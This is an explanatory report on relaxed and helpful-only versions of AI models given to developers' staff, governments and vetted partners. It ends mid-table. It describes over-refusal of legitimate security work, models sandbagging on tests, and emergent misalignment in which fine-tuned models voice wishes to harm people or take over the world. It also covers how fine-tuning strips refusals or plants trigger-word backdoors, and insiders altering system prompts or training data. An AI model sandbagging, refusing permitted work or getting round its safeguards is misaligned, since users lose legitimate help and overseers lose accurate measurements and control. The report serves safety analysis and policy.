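# AI model versions with fewer refusals for developers' staff, governments and partners

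## What relaxed versions are and who gets them

Companies that develop large AI models often keep or supply more than one version of each. The public version declines some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The company's own researchers, outside testers, security firms and government agencies may get a version that declines fewer. A relaxed version is any version of a model, or any form of access to it, with fewer refusals or looser rules than the public gets. A refusal occurs when the model itself declines a user's request or a filter around the model blocks the exchange.

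OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares GPT-5.5's responses to the same request at different access levels. A user points the model to the public notice of a security flaw in React Server Components, a component of many websites, and asks for a documented proof of concept, which is working code that exploits the flaw. Defenders can use such code to check that a repair holds, but attackers can use it to break into unrepaired servers. With default access, the user gets either a warning that flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or a refusal to write the exploit, with the offer of a harmless version scanner instead. A user whom OpenAI has vetted as a security professional gets a vulnerable demonstration server, the exploit code and a file of instructions.

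The vetted user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 gives defensive advice instead, even to this user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version that OpenAI previewed to a smaller group, writes the attack workflow and reports breaking into a local test service. OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate the differences between its access levels, so they do not show how often the models refuse ordinary security work.

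### What stands between a user and a harmful answer

GPT-5.5's own refusal to write the exploit was a trained one. The standard method for training refusals is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer then trains the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy of the weights includes it.

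The notice that flagged the chat came from a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests to the main model or its answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The developer can switch the classifier off for one customer and leave it on for everyone else.

The usage policy, the developer's written rules on what customers may do, backs up both. The policy can't block anything by itself, so the developer has to enforce it by checking identities, watching accounts and cutting off customers who break the terms. Enforcement requires some knowledge of what customers do, so OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on "zero data retention", under which the company keeps no record of a customer's requests.

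A deployed model's safety stack is its set of technical safeguards: trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI uses the term in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, about its deal with the Pentagon, where it says it keeps full discretion over the stack and lists the contract's own protections separately. The distinction matters when judging such a deal because the rules for a customer and the filters on the model can be relaxed independently.

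How much does each safeguard contribute? OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) has rare figures on this. Daybreak is the company's programme for vetted defenders, and the test set consists of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits or getting round a login. OpenAI counted how many of them each model carried out:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
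|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, system-level cyber guardrails removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the filters changed almost nothing on these requests because the trained refusals were still there. This doesn't show that the filters are useless, since they had little left to catch once the model had refused. The comparison has no figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the standard filters, which would show what the filters stop on their own. The numbers also come from an internal OpenAI test built to measure this change. Still, they suggest that "safeguards removed" can mean different things, because a customer with the filters off may have a model that still refuses nearly everything in the category the customer cares about.

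Each of these safeguards also causes false refusals, which are refusals of legitimate requests. The problem has existed for as long as the training method. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models responded to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for instance by recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. They explained that refusing is easier to learn than being useful, because a model can score well on harmful prompts by recognising them and saying that it can't answer. Their data made the problem worse. The people who probed for harm had marked the more harmful of two answers, which taught the model what to avoid but not how to reply well to a delicate question. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed the problem.

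Many cybersecurity defenders still meet high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Better filters would help only up to a point, because the defender and the attacker in the React example could type the same sentence, and no classifier that reads only that sentence can tell them apart. They differ in who they are and whose servers they mean to test. A developer can learn that only by checking the user, which is the basic case for giving some people a relaxed version.

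### Helpful-only models and milder versions

The most relaxed version is the helpful-only model, which is trained to carry out requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Unlike a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training and continues text, a helpful-only model has been trained as an assistant.

Such models go back to 2022 work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of human judgements. For one, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, a practice known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful of the two. The two aims conflicted, so a scoring model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. The team then trained some assistants on both sets and, for comparison, others on helpfulness alone. The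 helpful-only assistants were far easier to lead into harmful answers.

By December of that year, the comparison model had become part of the training process. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a helpful-only assistant prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They had the model criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite it, then trained a new model on the rewritten answers. A second stage used an AI model's judgements of harm in place of human ones. The developer therefore needed the obedient model to make the restrained one. Bai and colleagues noted in a footnote that more helpful models tend to do more harm because they "are willing to obey pernicious requests".

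Companies experiment with helpful-only models in their research but do not release them, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). One reason to have these models is to estimate what someone could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model, whereas a test of the public model shows what a user can get past the safeguards. Developers often have no such model ready and must build one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company may train a model for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so that no earlier version without refusals exists.

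Most relaxed versions stop well short of this. Some are the public model with certain filters turned off for certain users, and others have extra training to refuse less in one field. GPT-5.6-Cyber is the second kind, so a high completion rate on attack techniques doesn't show how it would answer a question about nerve agents. OpenAI tells applicants that its trusted access for cybersecurity does not remove all safeguards or all refusals.

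Companies' labels are a poor guide to how often a version refuses. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without saying how often they refused, and that models Meta described as running "without guardrails" still refused requests. Anyone approving access therefore needs a measured refusal rate for the kind of request at issue.

### The recipients

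Five kinds of recipient get relaxed versions, for different reasons.

| Recipient | Usual reason for access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | To measure the worst a model could do, and to make training data | Anthropic's researchers, who used a helpful-only assistant to train a harmless one (Bai and colleagues) |
| Outside evaluators | To check capabilities and safeguards independently of the developer | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) |
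| Vetted companies and researchers | To avoid false refusals in legitimate work | SpecterOps, a security firm, with GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) |
| Agencies of the developer's home state | To do defence and intelligence work that a public model tends to decline | US national security customers, with Anthropic's Claude Gov |
| Foreign governments | To test a model, or to use it under their own laws and institutions | The UK AI Security Institute, with GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) |

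Some recipients fit more than one row. The British institute is part of a foreign government from OpenAI's point of view, but it received the model to evaluate it. An intelligence service that wanted the same model for operations would raise different questions. The American center is both an evaluator and an agency of the home state. Not every government contract involves a relaxed version. OpenAI (2026) says its Pentagon agreement leaves its safeguards in place, and claims in the same statement that other AI companies, which are its competitors, have reduced or removed theirs.

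### Who may use a capability that already exists

A relaxed version mostly gives selected users access to capabilities the model already has. For example, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, with the relaxed access it gives vetted defenders. It concluded that the model had reached "critical", the top level of its scale for dangerous capabilities. The public version reviews and patches code but declines to write proof-of-concept exploits. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that fuller access went first to a small group of testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* adds that the company intends to relax the limits for trusted users, including for malware analysis.

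Relaxed versions differ from general models mostly in willingness, but extra training can also add skill. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant gain in ability. In OpenAI's tests, its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, beat the general model at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a harder exploit-building test in its standard setting and on another test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the latter result to its reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* nevertheless identified compliance as the main change, and noted that OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable a model may be before release but not who gets access to it.

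If the capability already exists, giving some people a relaxed version shifts the potential for misuse towards them. Whether this counts as an increase depends on the alternative. It adds possible misusers compared with a world where everyone has only the restricted model, but removes nearly all of them compared with a world where everyone has the unrestricted one. The real starting point is somewhere between the two, because users can sometimes trick a public model into answering requests it is meant to refuse, and Bowen and colleagues note that such tricks keep working as defences change. The easier it is to bypass the public safeguards, the smaller the difference between what recipients of the relaxed version and other users can do.

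The people with access to a relaxed version are principals, meaning people or organisations whose instructions a model follows. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists Claude's three principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the end users. The constitution sets out how Claude should behave, including how to weigh requests from each of them. But Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so an outsider cannot infer from the public text what a specialised version would refuse to do, or for whom.

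With an ordinary model, a harmful request succeeds only if someone intends the harm and the model complies. Removing the refusals eliminates the second condition, so what the model does depends on what its principal wants and on any remaining outside controls. A principal with good intentions only benefits, because the only refusals it loses are mistaken ones. But if a principal has bad intentions, or develops them after being vetted, the change removes a check that applied to each request and worked even if nobody else discovered the misuse.

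That obstacle is only partial. *PowerBench* (2026) tested how language models with no special relaxation respond to requests for help in shifting power, and found that they refused 23.6% of the requests that amounted to a power grab. Requests set in a government met more refusals than those in the average setting. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2% across models, so a buyer could get a much more or less restrained model by changing supplier. A refusal also may not stop a real plot, since a determined official can rephrase the request or go elsewhere. A helpful-only model, if it fits its definition, would lack even this partial check.

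The concern applies to developers' employees as well as their customers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that employees might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons. It argued that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use one. Stix and colleagues suspect that models used inside a company have weaker safeguards than the public ones, though they call this speculative because outside evidence is lacking. An employee with a helpful-only model is also a principal, but customer-vetting programmes do not screen employees.

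## Choosing which safeguard to relax

A developer that trusts a customer must still decide which safeguards to relax. It can retrain the model to refuse less, exempt the customer's account from the safety classifiers, write an exception to the usage policy into the contract, or let the model run outside the developer's cloud. Many arrangements combine several of these changes, but each differs in what it affects and how it can be undone.

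| Lever | What changes | How narrowly the developer can aim it | How fast the developer can withdraw it | What the developer can still see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's own tendency to refuse | By subject, imperfectly, and for every user of that version | At once if it hosts the model | All requests, if it hosts the model and keeps records |
| Classifier exemption | Which requests the filters block | By account, type of request and severity | At once | All requests, unless it also gives up monitoring |
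| Policy exception | What the customer may do under the contract | By agency, purpose and legal authority | As fast as the contract allows | The same as before |
| Place of operation | Who controls the computers | By site or device | Slowly or never, once the customer holds a copy | Often only what the customer reports |

### Retraining the model

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of its GPT-4o model. The company left safety-related requests and refusals out of the training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. A helpful-only version of another model, o3-mini, still refused in some domains. A milder approach is to keep most refusals but allow more requests in one field, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber.

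Training can make a model refuse fewer requests on a chosen subject, but the change applies to everyone who uses that version. The developer therefore needs a separate way to control who has access.

A developer could divide a subject into several levels of access. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological requests models refuse, recommends that models refuse one class of content to nearly everyone, open a second to verified scientists with institutional oversight, and leave a third open to all. Even the verified scientists would be refused some material on the most dangerous agents. The identity checks for this exist in neighbouring fields, but *BioTIER* notes that nobody has systematically deployed them for AI biosecurity.

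If the developer hosts the retrained model, it can move a customer back to the standard version at any time. Retraining takes longer than exempting a customer from a classifier, because the new version has to be trained and tested. The developer also has another set of weights to protect, and a thief who copies them gets a model that refuses less. A classifier exemption exists only on the developer's servers, so it isn't copied with the weights.

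### Exempting an account from the classifiers

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a set of proposals for giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, outlines a way to relax filters for some users. The filters would block dual-use requests, which can serve both attack and defence, for most users. Researchers who have proved their identity could make such requests, and in return the developer would log and monitor them more closely. OpenAI does something similar for vetted defenders. It says they meet fewer classifier refusals but still can't get help with credential theft or malware deployment.

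Filtering content and monitoring use are separate safeguards, and a developer can relax either one alone. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its Azure cloud, lets every customer adjust how severe content must be before the filters act. Customers need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can get it. They must apply separately to change abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves modified monitoring, its employees no longer review that customer's flagged prompts and answers. A customer with confidential data may need less monitoring but not weaker filters, while a malware analyst may need the reverse. A developer that grants both by habit loses the records that would show whether doing so was a mistake.

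An exemption from the filters doesn't stop refusals that the developer trained into the model, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost as much in OpenAI's test with its filters off as with them on. The approver therefore has to find out which safeguard is causing the refusals before choosing which one to relax.

Users can't easily fix the problem by explaining who they are, either. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a collegiate competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack and 34.3% for malware analysis, but zero for reading logs.

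Students who stated their authority, such as by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%, against 11.6% for the rest). They may have mentioned it mostly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. But when the researchers rephrased the refused prompts without the claim, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. The models are old and the researchers labelled the requests by keyword, so the exact rates may not hold today. Even so, exempting verified accounts is a sounder remedy than relying on claims typed into the chat.

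### Writing an exception to the usage policy

A written exception changes what the customer is allowed to do but doesn't change the software, so the customer can't use the exception if the model still refuses the newly permitted task. A customer that has the filters turned off but no written exception may break its contract by using the model's output.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) explains how the company adapts its rules for governments. Anthropic may, for example, let carefully selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design or use, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations remain. These exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2 in the company's framework for matching safeguards to capability.

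Anthropic decides whether an agency qualifies by considering whether the model suits the task, what legal authorities the agency has, and what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes. It also considers whether the agency will keep talking to the company and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. No classifier could determine these things from a prompt, because they concern the institution. Under its usage policy, Anthropic makes the final judgement on whether the restrictions and safeguards are adequate.

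A contract can permit one use and forbid another even when the two look identical on screen. For example, whether an analyst may ask for a summary of intercepted messages could depend on whose messages they are. No other safeguard can distinguish purposes as precisely, but a contract is also the easiest to break unnoticed, because it works only if somebody checks. A contractual exception doesn't itself reduce what the developer can see, but an agency that wants one may also want privacy, and the approver should treat that as a separate request.

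### Letting the model run elsewhere

While the model runs in the developer's cloud, the developer can update filters, read whatever logs it keeps and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes matching access to capability. It would require registration and identity checks for more capable systems, and might offer them as hosted services or gated downloads. These measures are meant to ensure that someone identifiable is accountable for the use, that there is a record of it, and that someone can intervene.

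A developer can have less visibility into how its model is used even when the model runs in a cloud. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense* reported that limits on using permissive models with zero data retention might also apply to some third-party platforms, where OpenAI knows less about the user and the request. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) lists an August 19 OpenAI announcement titled "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models", so OpenAI's position on retention may have changed since.

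When a model runs on a customer's own network, the developer may depend on the customer to install updates and pass on logs. The developer can withdraw support, but it needs the customer's cooperation or a technical lock to remove the model. Revoking a model on an offline device is harder still, because the order can't reach the device until it reconnects. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon avoids these problems by limiting deployment to the cloud.

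Moving a model to a customer's hardware weakens the developer's control over the other safeguards, even though the move doesn't by itself make the model refuse less. A customer that can read the weights can also retrain them. Running a relaxed version on its own hardware therefore gives the customer much more control than using the same version in the developer's cloud, even if both answer every test question identically.

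### Whether looser refusals spread to other fields

Retraining may lead a model to carry out harmful requests in fields where nobody meant to relax its safeguards. It may also make the model behave badly on ordinary requests, for example by suggesting a bank robbery to someone who needs money. Researchers call this second effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) treats lost refusals and emergent misalignment as related but distinct failures, and the evidence on them differs.

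In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found early evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can remove refusals. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and the openly released Llama-2-7b-Chat on 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 50.0%. The training and test sets didn't overlap, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

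Training on harmless data also weakened refusals. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Refusals weakened consistently more in some categories, including malware and fraud. A customer that tunes a model on its own documents could therefore weaken the model's malware refusals without anyone choosing to.

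Qi and colleagues partly offset the damage by mixing 100 examples of safe behaviour into a training set of 100 harmful ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was then 23.0% instead of 91.8%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning. They also trained a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of the plain test instructions, but to 63.3% when they added three trigger words. A developer that lets a customer fine-tune a model therefore can't rely on an ordinary test afterwards to reveal every behaviour the customer trained into it.

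Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that contained security holes, and its replies to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect but point out that the original study's best-known figure, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions picked afterwards for interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

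Neither experiment set out to relax one kind of refusal and keep the rest, which is what a developer wants from a specialist version. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, did. They took two small open models, Mistral and Qwen, and trained each to stop giving its usual refusals either on cybersecurity or on a broad category they called safety. Then they measured refusals in seven fields. These are some of the scores for Mistral, where 100 means that it refused every test prompt:

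| Field tested | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals reduced | Safety refusals reduced | Safety refusals reduced, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |

Cybersecurity training also lowered safety refusals but hardly affected the other fields in the table. Safety training lowered cybersecurity refusals almost as much as cybersecurity training did. Qwen showed a similar pattern. Its safety score fell only from 98 to 91 after the cybersecurity training, but its cybersecurity score fell from 93 to 13 after the safety training. To repair the losses, the researchers added examples of correct refusals from the affected fields. This fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but recovered less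 than a third of what it had lost on bias.

The breadth of the target therefore seems to matter a great deal, and Mushtaq and colleagues found a possible early warning sign. In the original Mistral, the internal pattern for safety overlapped with those of all the other fields, while the pattern for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety. A developer might use such measurements to decide where to test. After the cybersecurity training, Mistral also refused slightly more harmless prompts (44.5%, up from 42.0%). These prompts came from a general test set, not from security work, but the result suggests that a model can refuse fewer dangerous requests without refusing fewer harmless ones.

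Wang and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, trained without refusals, a misalignment score of 7% on 44 prompts. Its bad answers were confined to a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it was not malicious in general. When the researchers then rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the version with safety training. When they trained GPT-4o on written examples instead of with rewards, the two versions became misaligned about equally. A helpful-only model that behaves well may therefore be a poor starting point for training a specialist version.

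The 2026 work suggests that emergent misalignment is less universal than it had seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein tried the insecure-code training on 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, so a clean result on a small model is weak evidence that a large one will be unaffected. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, the researchers could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of the new skill.

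Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow task and found no strong run that stayed better aligned while fitting the training examples equally well. Both results can be true, because a model whose training stops early fits its examples less closely but may still do the job. The practical course is to save copies of the model during training and test several of them, instead of shipping the last one.

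*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separates the subject of a request from the kind of task. Misalignment carried over strongly to new subjects when the task, such as giving advice, stayed the same, and dropped sharply when the task changed. This suggests that tests of a version that explains attack techniques should cover explanations in chemistry or biology early on.

Harmful behaviour in many fields may depend on the same few weights, in which case training aimed at one field will tend to affect the others. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a small set of weights identified from one harmful field often reduced the misalignment caused by later training on another.

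A single overall score won't show this. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models after training on 13 datasets, using 3,202 items that cover eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. Models with nearly equal overall rates of bad behaviour misbehaved in quite different ways. Comparison models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no emergent misalignment. That is mildly reassuring for a developer that trains a cyber version on competent answers to sensitive questions, though Alpaca's effect on refusals is a reason to keep checking refusals separately.

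The evidence that lost refusals spread to other fields is stronger than the evidence that a carefully trained specialist version would turn malicious. Much of this evidence comes from small or old models and from deliberately bad training data, so it doesn't establish a rate for any current product. But it justifies asking for before-and-after refusal rates in fields that the developer did not intend to change.

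### Weighing false refusals against misuse

Relaxing any of the safeguards reduces false refusals but allows more successful misuse. In a hypothetical example, a vetted group sends 100,000 requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. The standard version blocks 20% of the legitimate requests and 95% of the malicious ones, while the relaxed version blocks 2% of the legitimate requests and 40% of the malicious ones.

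There are 99,900 legitimate requests in this group. The standard version blocks 19,980 of them and the relaxed version 1,998, so relaxing frees 17,982. Of the 100 malicious requests, 5 get through the standard version and 60 get through the relaxed one, which is 55 more. Now suppose that another group sends the same number of requests, but 1% are malicious:

| | Group with 0.1% malicious | Group with 1% malicious |
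|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests freed | 17,982 | 17,820 |
| Extra malicious requests let through | 55 | 550 |
| Freed for each extra malicious one | about 327 | about 32 |

Both groups use the same model with the same error rates, but the trade-off is ten times worse for the second. Whether either ratio is acceptable depends on how much harm a malicious request does. If the developer judges one extra malicious success to be as bad as 100 false refusals, relaxing the safeguard is worthwhile when fewer than about one request in 307 is malicious, which is true of the first group but not the second. If a malicious success is as bad as 1,000 false refusals, as it might be with help towards a dangerous pathogen, relaxing is worthwhile for neither group. The same version can therefore suit one group but not another, or suit a group for only one subject.

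The 20% in the example is plausible, since the most cautious model that Campbell and colleagues tested refused 19.5% of legitimate requests. The share of malicious requests is much harder to estimate. If reviewers could recognise every malicious request, they would find about one in a sample of 1,000 requests from the first group and ten in a sample of the same size from the second. That is enough to tell these two groups apart, but not to distinguish 0.1% from 0.3% reliably. A developer that has given up monitoring can't take such samples.

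The sum also treats requests as independent. Real users can rephrase after a refusal, so the standard version probably stops less than 95% of misuse and blocks less than 20% of legitimate work. Malicious requests may also come from only a few accounts. In that case, cutting off those accounts does more good than making the model refuse more for the whole group, and the developer needs to be able to withdraw access one account at a time.

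### Signs of a bad choice

A change that relaxes more than the complaint requires is a warning sign. A security team that can't get malware analysed doesn't need a helpful-only model, which would also answer questions about nerve agents. The approver needs to know which safeguard is causing the refusals before choosing what to relax. If the classifiers are blocking the work, exempting that team's accounts for that type of request is enough. If the model was trained to refuse the work, the team needs a specialist version, which the developer should offer only to approved users instead of loosening the public model.

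A developer should not make a permanent change to meet a temporary need. A customer with a three-month testing contract should not receive model weights that it can keep, or a policy exception with no end date. Hosted access can end with the contract. The exemption should expire by default on the same day, so that extending it requires a new request and a review of how the customer used it.

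## Giving helpful-only models to a developer's own staff

The main users of a helpful-only model are employees of the company that built it. They use it to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, to produce harmful examples for training safety classifiers, and as a baseline for research on safeguards.

### Measuring ability without refusals

Suppose a developer sets a model 100 dangerous tasks, of which it is able to solve 80, and the model refuses half of them. If the refusals fall evenly on the tasks it can solve and the ones it can't, it attempts 50 and solves 40:

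80% × (1 − 50%) = 40%

The score of 40% is half the model's real ability. A developer that adds stronger safeguards once a model passes 60% would not add them here, although a thief who copied the weights and trained the refusals away would have a model that solves 80%. Refusals also distort comparisons between versions. A successor with the same ability that refuses only a quarter of the tasks would score 60%, a rise of 20 points caused entirely by fewer refusals.

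Dividing the score by the share of tasks attempted gives the right answer here (40% ÷ 50% = 80%), but only because the refusals fell evenly. If all 50 refusals fell on tasks the model could have solved, it would solve 30 of the remaining 50, and the corrected score would be 60%. If the refusals included all 20 tasks it couldn't solve, it would solve every task it attempted, and the corrected score would be 100%. The developer can't tell from the score and the refusal rate which of these happened. A helpful-only model attempts everything, so its score needs no correction.

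Even that score can be too low. Helpful-only training left some refusals in OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, so testers should report how often the model refused during the test. A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checked for this during a 24-hour review before it began using Claude Mythos Preview internally, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to what developers should tell regulators about the models they use in-house.

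### Harmful examples and a research baseline

A safety classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless, and a model that refuses is a poor source of harmful ones. If it refuses 95% of dangerous prompts, the developer has to send 20,000 to get 1,000 answers. Those answers would also be unrepresentative, because they come from prompts that the model did not detect as dangerous. The classifier would see few of the direct, detailed answers that are most important to block. A helpful-only model can write such answers in many styles and languages. It can also write harmless answers on the same subjects, so that the classifier learns to tell the two apart. Anthropic's constitutional AI research in 2022 used a helpful-only assistant in a similar way.

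This work leaves the developer with a lot of dangerous text, which needs as much protection as the model. But most of the people who train the classifier can work from the text without access to the model that generated it.

Researchers use a helpful-only model as a baseline to measure what each safeguard contributes. If it completes 80 of 100 harmful requests and the public model completes four, trained refusals account for the difference of 76. The developer measures a classifier by running it on the helpful-only model's answers. OpenAI's comparison of its cyber models had no test of this kind.

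### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes several uses of helpful-only versions. Delaney and colleagues note that such versions existed alongside the standard model during training. Anthropic used one in a trial of how much the model helps people write virology protocols. One comparison group had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and another had no AI help. The Opus group matters because an insider or a thief gains only what the new model adds to the help people could already get. Anthropic also used helpful-only versions to test how well the model could evade safeguards and run influence operations.

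OpenAI runs its cybersecurity evaluations without the classifiers that protect its products, to estimate a model's maximum ability. OpenAI (2026) described the models in its July 2026 tests as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". That description covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't establish that the models were helpful-only.

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has to assume that someone will remove its refusals. OpenAI faced this problem before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. To estimate how dangerous attackers could make gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made versions as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. This goes further than making a helpful-only model, since an attacker might add skill as well as remove refusals.

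Wallace and colleagues compared the hostile versions of gpt-oss with closed models and with other open ones. The hostile versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below "high", the level under "critical" on the company's danger scale. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the work and agreed that the hostile versions had not reached "high". Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the models.

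The study's findings are more reassuring because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But it covers only two fields and the methods of mid-2025, and OpenAI can't recall the weights if someone later finds a better way to train them. The comparison with other open models shows only that one more release added little danger. If every developer justifies its releases this way, many small additions can greatly increase the danger without any single release looking reckless.

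### Misuse by insiders

An employee with a helpful-only model doesn't have to work around refusals, and may have the model before the public has anything comparable. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

Stix and colleagues use the term "privileged access" for a group's ability and permission to use a system before its external release, and describe three forms. The whole company may have it, possibly including contractors. Selected teams may have it because of their expertise, seniority or security clearance. Or it may be limited to a few people at the top, such as the executives and the board, the executives alone, or, in the most restrictive case, only the chief executive. Stix and colleagues present these as possibilities because companies publish little about their actual arrangements.

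Giving fewer people access to a helpful-only model lowers the chance that someone misuses it, but can also make misuse harder to detect. If each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one case is 63% with 1,000 users, 4.9% with 50 and 0.5% with five. But when only a few leaders have access, few colleagues are in a position to notice misuse, and the leaders may control the staff who would investigate it. Stix and colleagues expect little meaningful oversight in this case, and arguments about AI-assisted coups start from the same situation. A company that cuts the number of users therefore needs someone outside the group to check what its members do.

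The damage an insider can do also depends on what else that person can change. An employee who could edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request, might tell the system always to act in that employee's interest. Stix and colleagues give a loosely related example from a public product. According to 2025 reports, which an xAI engineer appeared to confirm, the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A rogue employee with access to training could go further and alter the data so that later models have a hidden loyalty.

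What would show that a company has this risk under control? Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence they want from developers by means, motive and opportunity:

| Question | Evidence they ask for |
|---|---|
| Means: how much harm could the model help an insider do? | Trials and test scores in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, compared with public models; whether the model refuses clearly harmful instructions even from authorised staff |
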